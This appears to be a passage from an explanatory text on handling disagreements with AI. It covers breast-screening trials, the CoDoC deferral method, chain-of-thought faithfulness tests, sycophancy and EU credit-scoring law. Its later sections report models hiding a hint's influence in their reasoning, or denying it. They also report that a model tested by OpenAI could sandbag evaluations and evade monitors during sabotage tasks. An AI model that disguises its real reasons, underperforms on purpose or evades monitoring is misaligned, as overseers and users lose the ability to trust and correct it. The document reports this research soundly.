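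A second reader finds many cancers that the first one misses. In Norway, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that one of the two radiologists had judged the mammogram normal in 23% of the cancers that screening found. Arbitration by a panel then limits needless recalls. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, reviewed 815 disputes from two years at one unit in Northern Ireland. The panel recalled 312 of the women and found 40 cancers. Panels also make mistakes. In the Norwegian programme, women whose cases the panel had dismissed were more likely to develop cancer later than women whose mammograms both radiologists had judged normal.

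### Using AI to decide how many people read a scan

Double reading takes a lot of expert time, and reserving the second reader for the riskiest scans can save some of it. The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the first group, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

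The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. The first row of the table comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

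| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI support. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial does not prove that the AI arrangement lowers the interval cancer rate. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the arrangement if it raised the rate by no more than 20%, and it passed because their estimate runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

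Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening or would never have caused symptoms, in which case treatment does the woman no good. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

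The MASAI trial changed both the number of readers and what they saw on the screen, so its results can't show how well radiologists handled AI marks they disagreed with.

### A second look after the radiologist has decided

The German PRAIM study did track individual disagreements. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The AI tagged more than half of the scans as "normal" before anyone read them. It scored 1.5% as highly suspicious, but did not show this to the radiologist until she had reached a verdict. If she had judged the scan normal, a prompt then marked the suspicious area, and she had to accept or reject it.

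The table follows these prompts among the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI.

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| The AI scored the scan as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist passed the scan and saw the prompt | 2,233 |
| The radiologist changed her decision | 1,077 |
| The consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors confirmed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists changed their decision after 48% of the prompts, and one cancer was found for every 11 prompts shown. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be a slight overstatement, since another radiologist also read each scan and could have sent some of these cases to the conference anyway.

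The breast radiologists at Urbanside mostly ignored their tool's marks. The German radiologists may have responded differently because their prompts were rare. A prompt appeared for fewer than one woman in 100, so they could take each one seriously. They typically spent 99 seconds on a scan with a highly suspicious score, compared with 30 seconds on one the AI had left unclassified.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected prompts were right. If the women concerned had only the average risk for the study, there would be about seven cancers among them. If radiologists had accepted and rejected prompts at random, there would be about 220, the same proportion as among the accepted prompts. The true number is probably between the two, and Eisemann and colleagues plan to investigate it with two to three years of follow-up.

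In disputes in the other direction, radiologists sent 8,032 scans to the conference although the AI had tagged them as normal. The conference recalled 1,905 of the women, and 20 had cancer, or about one for every 400 disputes. A radiologist who disagrees with this AI should therefore give far more weight to its finding that a scan is suspicious than to her own suspicion of a scan it has tagged as normal. A single figure for the AI's accuracy on all disputed cases would hide the difference between the two kinds of dispute.

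Eisemann and colleagues estimate that screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and led to slightly fewer recalls (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3). But radiologists chose when to use the AI, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged scans with the AI software, then switched to their old software for the rest because it had a better zoom. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers adjusted for which radiologists had read each scan and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. Before this adjustment, the difference was about half a cancer per 1,000 women, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on it. Several checks supported the adjusted figure, and the randomised Swedish trial also found more cancers with AI.

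About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000) were at an early stage, with the abnormal cells still inside the milk ducts. Some of these would never have spread.

PRAIM did not measure reading time without AI, so the AI's effect on workload is uncertain. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans the AI tagged as normal, reading would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while cancer detection would still have been about 17% higher than without AI. The 20 cancers that radiologists found among those scans would have been missed.

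Showing radiologists the AI's opinion only after they have decided may also prevent a problem described in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. Radiologists in that experiment read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, and discussed them in consensus meetings. With AI marks, they caught 75% of the cancers, compared with 81% without, but they also raised fewer false alarms. They may have been reassured when the AI marked nothing. Cancer is far rarer in ordinary screening, so the effect could be smaller there.

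### What panels do when only the AI is suspicious

An AI can also replace the second radiologist, and the panel then has to settle disagreements between a person and a machine. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on past mammograms from two London centres. After exclusions, the study included 45,602 women with more than three years of follow-up, which showed who had later developed cancer. Working in pairs, 22 mammogram readers arbitrated 8,732 cases, including disagreements between the original two human readers and disagreements between one human reader and Google's AI.

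Before arbitration, the AI seemed to offer much earlier detection. The table shows the share of cancers diagnosed later that at least one reader had flagged at the original screening, and the share still flagged after the panel's decision.

| | Two people: before panel | Two people: after | Person and AI: before panel | Person and AI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
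| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The panels discarded most of the AI's advantage. They dismissed 93 cancers that it had flagged, including 28 interval cancers and 52 that screening found three years later. But they also dismissed 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms, so about 96% of their dismissals were right. Accepting all the overruled flags would have meant recalling about 25 women without cancer for each extra woman with cancer.

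The researchers knew where the tumour was for 84 of the 93 cancers. In 36 of these, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a panel that examined the marked area could reasonably have found nothing there. In 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and in most of the rest it had marked both the cancer and harmless areas.

The panels also had information the AI lacked, because they could see a woman's earlier mammograms. About three-quarters of the 93 dismissed cancers had earlier images, compared with half of all cases that went to arbitration with the AI as a reader. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers sometimes dismissed a flag because the breast had not changed. These cases show that information the AI lacks can sometimes lead people to reject good advice. They don't show that the panels were wrong to use the earlier images, which may well have helped them reject many false alarms.

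With the AI as second reader, the final results were about as accurate as with two human readers. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that already reviewed every proposed recall. Warren and colleagues still estimate that total reading time would fall by about 40%, based on a rough assumption about how long arbitration takes.

Panels may also be stricter with an AI than with a colleague. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports on the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, where the AI was a third reader for 54,991 women.

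| Who flagged the scan | Share that the panel recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% |

For every 1,000 flags, the panels found about five cancers when the flag came from one radiologist and ten when it came from the AI alone, although they recalled far fewer women flagged only by the AI. This suggests that they should have followed the AI more often. But the 22% overstates the likely benefit because it covers only the flags that the panels found most convincing, and any others they accepted would probably have included fewer cancers. Testing a panel that isn't told whether a flag came from a person or the AI could show how much of the difference was due to distrust.

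A third reader creates a lot of extra work, even if the panel treats its flags fairly. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI to double reading for 15,356 German women. Cases sent to consensus discussion rose from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838, and the programme found ten more cancers, one for every 86 extra discussions. Nine of the ten were invasive, all of a less aggressive type. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists caught, including four of the aggressive triple-negative type, so it could not safely have replaced both radiologists.

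Programmes can reduce this burden by changing the rule for disputes. Lehnen and colleagues describe an earlier project by Ng and colleagues in which a single radiologist, not a full panel, reviewed the scans that only the AI had flagged. Detection still rose by 7%. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that when AI replaced a reader, the change in recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The large increases came from studies that counted a scan as positive if either the person or the AI flagged it.

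### Learning from past cases whose answer to take

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, which is designed to prevent disagreements by learning from past cases when an AI is more reliable than a clinician. It needs only three facts about each case: the AI's score from 0 (certainly healthy) to 1 (certainly diseased), the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that CoDoC does not need the medical images or access to the AI's inner workings, so a hospital could use it with a completely opaque product.

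An invented set of 3,000 past cases shows the principle:

| AI's score | Cases | AI right | Clinician right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 2,000 | 1,990 | 1,960 | AI |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 800 | 560 | 680 | Clinician |
| 0.8 to 1 | 200 | 180 | 160 | AI |

The AI alone is right in 91% of cases and the clinician in about 93%. Using whichever is more accurate in each row raises this to 95%. When a new patient arrives, the AI scores the image first. If the score is very low or very high, the AI's answer is used. If the score is in the middle, a clinician judges the case without the AI.

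The real method has two refinements. Instead of simply counting correct answers, CoDoC maximises

*λ* × share of diseased patients detected + (1 − *λ*) × share of healthy patients cleared

where the hospital chooses *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, according to how much it values detection. CoDoC also replaces fixed bands with smooth curves. With few confirmed cancers, one unusual case could otherwise move the boundary between the AI's cases and the clinician's.

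Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, with double reading for the cases it left to people. It reduced false alarms by 25% compared with double reading alone, found as many cancers, and cut the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, it improved on three of five commercial AI systems for tuberculosis screening. For the other two, it gained almost nothing even when the researchers let it learn directly from the test cases, which should have made success easy. Those systems' scores contained too little information about when a radiologist would do better. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before adopting such a method.

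All these tests used historical data, so they don't show how CoDoC would perform in a clinic. Its rule may also go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, where live cases differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset the AI's threshold. As with automated demand forecasts, anything a clinician knows that the AI doesn't goes unused in the cases CoDoC gives to the AI.

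### Which business decisions suit these procedures

Breast screening programmes see many similar cases, eventually confirm diagnoses, and have experts with time to take another look. The number of cases matters because the important ones can be rare. For example, the British data used to develop CoDoC included only 1,198 cancers among 60,755 cases. Even in breast screening, confirmation is slow and incomplete. A recalled woman usually has an answer within weeks, but a cancer that everyone missed may not appear for years.

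Few business decisions meet all three conditions equally well. The ratings below are rough judgements about typical firms.

| Decision | Many similar cases | Later confirmation | Time for a second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious card payments | Yes | Usually, from the customer | Often, if the payment can wait |
| Stock forecasts | Yes | Yes, except for sales lost to empty shelves | Yes, for the most valuable products |
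| Small loans | Yes | Only for approved loans | Yes |
| Senior appointments | No | Slow, and only for the person hired | Yes |
| Buying another company | No | Slow and hard to interpret | Yes |

Card payments and stock forecasts are the most similar to breast screening. For senior appointments and acquisitions, a firm can still ask for a second opinion, but it will have too few past cases to learn whose answer to take. A lender has plenty of cases but doesn't see whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. It could find out by approving a small random sample of the disputed applications it would otherwise reject, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

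Expert time also limits how many disputes a firm can arbitrate. Suppose a lender handles 10,000 applications a month and its staff disagree with the AI about 800 of them. At ten minutes each, arbitration would take about 133 hours, or most of one full-time employee's month. If the AI has been right in 95% of the past disputes in which it was most confident, the lender could accept its answer in such cases and arbitrate the rest. Staff would still need a way to send a case to arbitration when they have information the AI lacks.

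## Language models whose stated reasons may not be their real ones

Most of the tools in the earlier sections gave an answer without a reason. A language model nearly always gives a reason, so the user has to ask whether that reason reflects how the model actually produced the answer.

Suppose a purchasing manager asks a chatbot whether to renew a supplier's contract. She gives it two years of prices and delivery records, and mentions that her finance director wants to renew. She would rather switch. The chatbot recommends renewal because the supplier's prices have been stable. If it would have recommended switching had she not mentioned the director, its stated reason isn't the real one. She may then think that the director and the chatbot independently disagree with her, when the chatbot has only repeated the director's opinion.

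### Testing a stated reason with a hint

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones by adding a hint to a question. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts how Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using hints such as an answer attributed to an expert. The hints shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

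In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. These models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to Young, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its working 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Working that left out the hint tended to be longer than working that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that the working is faithful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote in its working that the question contained no hints, although a hint had influenced its answer.

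Young's own experiment covered 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and followed four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with no hint.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If the answer moves to that option, the hint counts as the cause.
4. Another language model reads the working and judges whether it acknowledges the hint's influence.

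With 498 questions and 12 models, Young tried each hint 5,976 times.

| What the hint told the model | Times the answer moved to the hinted option | Share of these in which the working acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
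| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The two hints that most resemble ordinary conversation have the lowest acknowledgement rates. The professor's opinion, which is much like the remark about the finance director, changed the answer to about a third of the questions, and in nearly half of those cases the working did not acknowledge it. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in its working but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps models acknowledge a respectable opinion less often because it contains nothing improper to comment on.

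Across all five hints, the working mentioned the influence in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models, and larger models did not do consistently better than smaller ones.

These percentages are rough. A second method of judging the same texts, which began with a keyword search, gave 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor's opinion. A mention of the professor in the working is easy to spot, but deciding whether the working relied on him takes interpretation. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

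The cases attributed to a hint can also include changes that would have happened anyway. If answers changed to the hinted option for unrelated reasons in just 2% of attempts, that would account for about 120 of the 650 cases in the first row. In those cases, the hint would have had no influence for the model's working to acknowledge.

Users may not see the working. Young searched the working and the final answers separately for words that referred to the hint, such as "professor". On average, these words appeared in about 87.5% of the workings but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but much of it could arise because final answers usually leave out most of the working. Either way, users who read only the answer will often not learn about the hint.

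### When it matters where a reason came from

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, the remark about the finance director might lead the chatbot to look harder at the case for renewal and find that prices really have been stable. Its stated reasoning would omit the remark but correctly report what it found.

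Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that these explanations usually describe why an answer is correct, not why the model produced it. The manager may not need to know where an argument came from if she can check it, and she can easily look up the prices. But she also has to weigh stable prices against late deliveries, and no record gives the right weighting. For that part of the recommendation she can rely only on the chatbot's explanation, so an influence it leaves out could mislead her.

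*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that stated reasons can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and defends it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely. The manager could test the chatbot by asking in one session whether renewing is better than switching, and in another whether switching is better than renewing. If it answers yes both times, she shouldn't rely on either argument.

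Newer models' reasoning isn't necessarily easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's monitorability is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability means how well someone can detect misconduct by reading a model's working. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra has more control over what its working contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text.

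Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. The tests don't measure how often Astra gives a manager an incomplete reason for a recommendation. But OpenAI's monitors still miss things even though they read Astra's reasoning, and a customer who sees only the final answer has less information. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

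### How explanations and sources change reliance

Kim and colleagues tested how people respond to the reasons given with an AI's answers. They gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers prepared the answers in 2024 with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, and made half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The last column of the table is calculated from the first two.

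| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both, while adding sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which helped people tell the two apart.

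Sources alone gave the best overall result, but only because Theta was wrong so often. If people responded the same way to a model that was right more than about 57% of the time, they would make more correct decisions with both sources and explanations. With a model that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone, but they would do better still by accepting everything the model said. An organisation therefore needs to know how often the model is right on the questions its staff ask before it can choose the best display.

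Explanations also discouraged further questions. When Theta was wrong and gave only its answer, participants said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time. This fell to 28% when Theta added an explanation and 26% when it also gave sources. Participants' confidence in their final answers rose too, although most of those answers were wrong.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked on links still usually gave the wrong answer, but they were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't use them. Clicking roughly doubled the time spent on a question. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the difference in accuracy may not all be due to the sources.

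Some explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. 70% of participants agreed with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Contradictions helped people catch mistakes, as they did for the loan evaluators described earlier, but most participants still accepted the wrong answer.

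A consistent explanation also offers little reassurance that an answer is right. All 12 explanations for right answers were consistent, but so were nine of the 12 for wrong ones. If half of Theta's answers are right, a consistent explanation raises the chance that an answer is right only from 50% to 57% (12 out of 21).

### Accepting an answer because it is puzzling

People sometimes blame themselves when they can't make sense of a suggestion. *Sensemaking and AI* (di Prisco and Dello Russo, 2026) reports three experiments in which people filled in the missing numbers in a series of puzzles. The early puzzles led them to expect numbers that keep rising. In the first experiment, half the participants received unexpected feedback after the third puzzle that their answer was wrong. The fourth puzzle was 4, 12, ?, 28, ?. The obvious solution adds eight each time, which gives 20 and 36. Some participants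 could view an unexplained suggestion of 40 and 36, supposedly from an AI that had been 70% accurate in earlier tests.

Of the 93 people who saw the suggestion, 27 adopted it, and 24 of those could not explain it. They adopted it even though the researchers had announced that a correct answer without an explanation would earn only half the bonus. The odds of adopting the suggestion were about three times as high among people who had just received the negative feedback. People who had received positive feedback were more likely to dismiss the suggestion without trying to understand it.

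In the second experiment, 50 students solved the puzzles while thinking aloud. Eleven accepted the suggestion, and seven of these spent all their remaining time trying to explain the AI's numbers and never looked for a solution of their own. One of them recalled thinking, "maybe the AI is wrong... but it isn't wrong".

In the third experiment, all 163 participants received the negative feedback, and some saw a suggestion of 48, which fits no pattern, instead of 40. Only 65% of that group gave a valid answer, compared with 90% of those who saw no suggestion. In IESEG's summary of the research, *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, di Prisco says that blind reliance is even stronger when the output is clearly wrong or absurd. The paper offers weaker support for that claim. The absurd suggestion led to more blind acceptance than one that fitted the expected pattern, but the difference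 was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

The samples were small, and number puzzles are very different from decisions at work. The AI in the experiments gave no reasons, so participants had to find a justification for 40 themselves. A language model would have supplied one immediately, perhaps even for 48. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a supplied justification would make people more likely to accept the answer, although neither study tested the two effects together. If they combine, the purchasing manager may be most easily misled just after another of her decisions has gone badly.

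### Why objecting to an answer is a weak test

A user who doubts a recommendation may tell the chatbot it is wrong and see whether it changes its answer. This would be a good test if models changed wrong answers much more readily than right ones.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measured how often two very small models changed their answers to trivia questions after an objection. The models replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases, but corrected a wrong answer only about 13% of the time. If such a model got 60 of 100 questions right, objecting to every answer would make about 25 right answers wrong and correct about five wrong ones, leaving 40 right. Objecting to every answer would increase the number of right answers only if fewer than about 24 were right to begin with.

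Larger models are much firmer on some subjects. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) analysed 103,939 replies from eight models under 13 kinds of pressure. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models gave up well-established facts only 1.3% of the time. They gave way more often on logic puzzles, especially when disproving the user's answer took many clues. On the hardest puzzles, two of the models adopted the user's wrong answer 19.2% and 12.5% of the time. With reasoning set to the maximum, both figures fell to zero.

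Most of the concessions on hard questions came from models that couldn't reliably solve them, so a model that backs down may not be able to answer the question reliably. But the user can't tell from the concession whether the original answer was right. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenging models without offering another answer made them abandon right answers but didn't correct wrong ones. Asking the question again didn't correct wrong answers either.

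An answer that the model keeps after an objection is also weak evidence, if the model keeps its wrong answers almost as often as its right ones. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and after an objection it keeps 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. An answer it keeps has an 82% chance of being right, barely higher than before the objection. If the model changes its answer, there is still a 57% chance that the original was right, so a manager who takes the change as proof that she was right will be wrong more often than not.

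Published figures for yielding can also include changes that pressure didn't cause, because models sometimes give a different answer the second time even if nobody objects. Researchers therefore need a control condition without pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that an earlier comparison of ten models lacked this control.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* recommends that users state the question without their preferred answer, simplify problems that are hard to verify, and ask for evidence on open questions. An objection is also more useful when it contains new information. If the manager knows that the supplier is about to close its main factory, she can add that fact and ask again, preferably in a new session that doesn't include her disagreement with the chatbot's first recommendation.

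### Checking the facts an answer cites

The most direct check is to open the sources. This worked in Kim and colleagues' experiment partly because the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They cite research that found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements in the answers of popular AI search engines, and a medical case study in which ChatGPT invented its sources. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six cases that a language model had made up. Searching for the case names would have shown that the cases didn't exist, whatever the model's reasons for citing them.

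Checking a source takes time but doesn't require trusting the model. However, it covers only what the answer mentions. If the purchasing manager looks up the supplier's prices, she will find that they have been stable, but she won't learn whether the answer left out a rival's lower price.

### Asking again in a fresh session

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty, because a model that gives different answers is probably uncertain. Each attempt should start in a new session, since an earlier answer in the same session may influence the next one. In Young's experiment, telling the models that they had previously chosen a certain option switched 11% of their answers to that option, and the models acknowledged this hint less often than any other in their written reasoning.

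An invented example shows how much asking a question repeatedly can help. A chatbot answers 100 yes/no questions. It is always right on 70 of them and always wrong on ten, and on the other 20 each answer has an even chance of being right. Asked once, it is right 80% of the time. The table shows the average results if the user asks each question in three separate sessions.

| Type of question | Number | All three answers right | All three answers wrong | Answers differ |
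|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 72.5 | 12.5 | 15 |

When all three answers agree, they are right about 85% of the time (72.5 out of 85), a modest improvement on 80%. With more sessions, nearly all the random questions would produce conflicting answers, but the ten that the chatbot always gets wrong would still produce matching ones, so answers that agree could never have more than an 87.5% chance of being right. The main benefit is finding the 15 questions on which the answers differ, which the user can send to a colleague to decide.

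Fresh sessions also let a user run a version of the hint test. The purchasing manager could ask three times with the remark about the finance director and three times without it. If the chatbot recommends renewal only when the remark is included, his opinion probably changed the recommendation, even if no explanation mentions it. If it recommends renewal every time, the remark probably made no difference, although all six answers could share another mistake.

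### Asking a second model

A second model is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first, and giving both the same prompt can make their errors overlap. In Young's experiment, every hint for a given question pointed all 12 models to the same wrong option, and even the most resistant model moved to it about 20% of the time. If the manager pastes the same request into two chatbots, including the director's opinion, both may agree with the director only because his opinion was in the prompt.

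Two models' answers also stop being independent if users show one model's answer to the other. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models exercises together with a wrong answer and a justification for it. When the justification was a mistaken solution written by another model, performance fell by 34% on average. Two other kinds of justification lowered it by only 11% and 7%. A fluent mistake by one model can therefore mislead another, so each should answer before seeing the other's answer.

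Having the models debate doesn't reliably solve this. *Who Flips?* (2026) cites experiments in which debate between cooperative models improved their reasoning and factual accuracy, and others in which adversarial debate overturned correct judgements. Models in a debate can also give in to each other, as they do to users, and reach a consensus that adds no evidence.

Ibrahim and colleagues warn that shared weaknesses can cause widespread failures when many organisations buy the same AI systems. The manager may also count one answer twice if she seeks a second opinion from a consultant who has put the same question to the same chatbot.

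### Keeping a record of results

The record of disputes described in the first section shows how often a model was right, whatever reasons it gave. But language models answer so many kinds of question that one overall figure would be misleading. Under pressure, the same models that gave up 1.3% of well-established facts changed their answers to hard puzzles much more often. The record should therefore separate tasks such as looking up a regulation from tasks such as choosing a supplier.

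Each category then needs enough cases. If a chatbot has been right in 30 of 50 disputes, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 46% and 74%. A firm that uses a chatbot to classify invoices might collect 50 disputes in a few weeks, but one that renews a handful of supplier contracts a year never will. For supplier contracts, the manager has to rely more on checking the facts and asking the chatbot again in fresh sessions.

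A provider may also change the model while the record is growing. Young lists a possible update to DeepSeek-R1 among the reasons its score differed so much from the one Anthropic reported. An organisation should therefore note which version gave each answer. It can also test every new version on the same set of past cases, with the known outcomes hidden from the model. The results will be too favourable if the cases were public and the model learned their outcomes in training.

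## Legal duties to explain decisions and to oversee AI

European and American law impose two separate duties, one to give reasons to the person a decision affects and the other to keep a human in place who is able to disagree with the system. A bank that refuses someone a loan, for example, may have to tell the applicant why, even if its own staff don't know. A lender could fulfil either duty without the other. Its officers might be free to overrule a score that nobody can explain, or it might send applicants a clear account of a formula that no officer may overrule.

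### When a credit score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

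In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed the exemption that the word "solely" might seem to give any lender that has an employee sign off on each refusal. A lender had turned down a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. The agency told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

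The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have had nobody to get the information from, because the agency had it but no duty to give it, and the bank generally didn't have it.

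The Court did not say what percentage of low-scoring applicants a lender must refuse before the score counts as decisive. If a bank's officers approve two of every 100 applicants who score below its cut-off, the score is plainly deciding nearly all of these cases, but that is much harder to argue if they approve 40. A lender's record of how often its staff override the score could therefore become legal evidence of whether they use their own judgement, although a high override rate doesn't show that they use it well.

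### What an explanation has to contain

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Austrian court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this account was untrue. The information CK received showed very good credit standing, while the assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

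The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" rules out explanations that give a plausible reason that did not produce the result, as many language models' explanations do. A company must explain even a complex system, but it can't do so by sending a mathematical formula or a description of every step, because most people could not understand them. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used and how.

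The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company might say, for example, that CK would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. The company can find this out by changing the input and rerunning the model, so it can give this kind of explanation even if nobody understands how the model works inside.

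Checking whether an explanation is true is harder. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own to check for consistency. The CJEU did not make disclosing all of this a general requirement. A formula would help an expert catch a false explanation, but it would not help most applicants understand the decision. An applicant who suspects an explanation is false may therefore need a regulator or a court to examine the system.

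They can do so even if the company claims a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the CJEU held that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR.

### Specific reasons under US lending law

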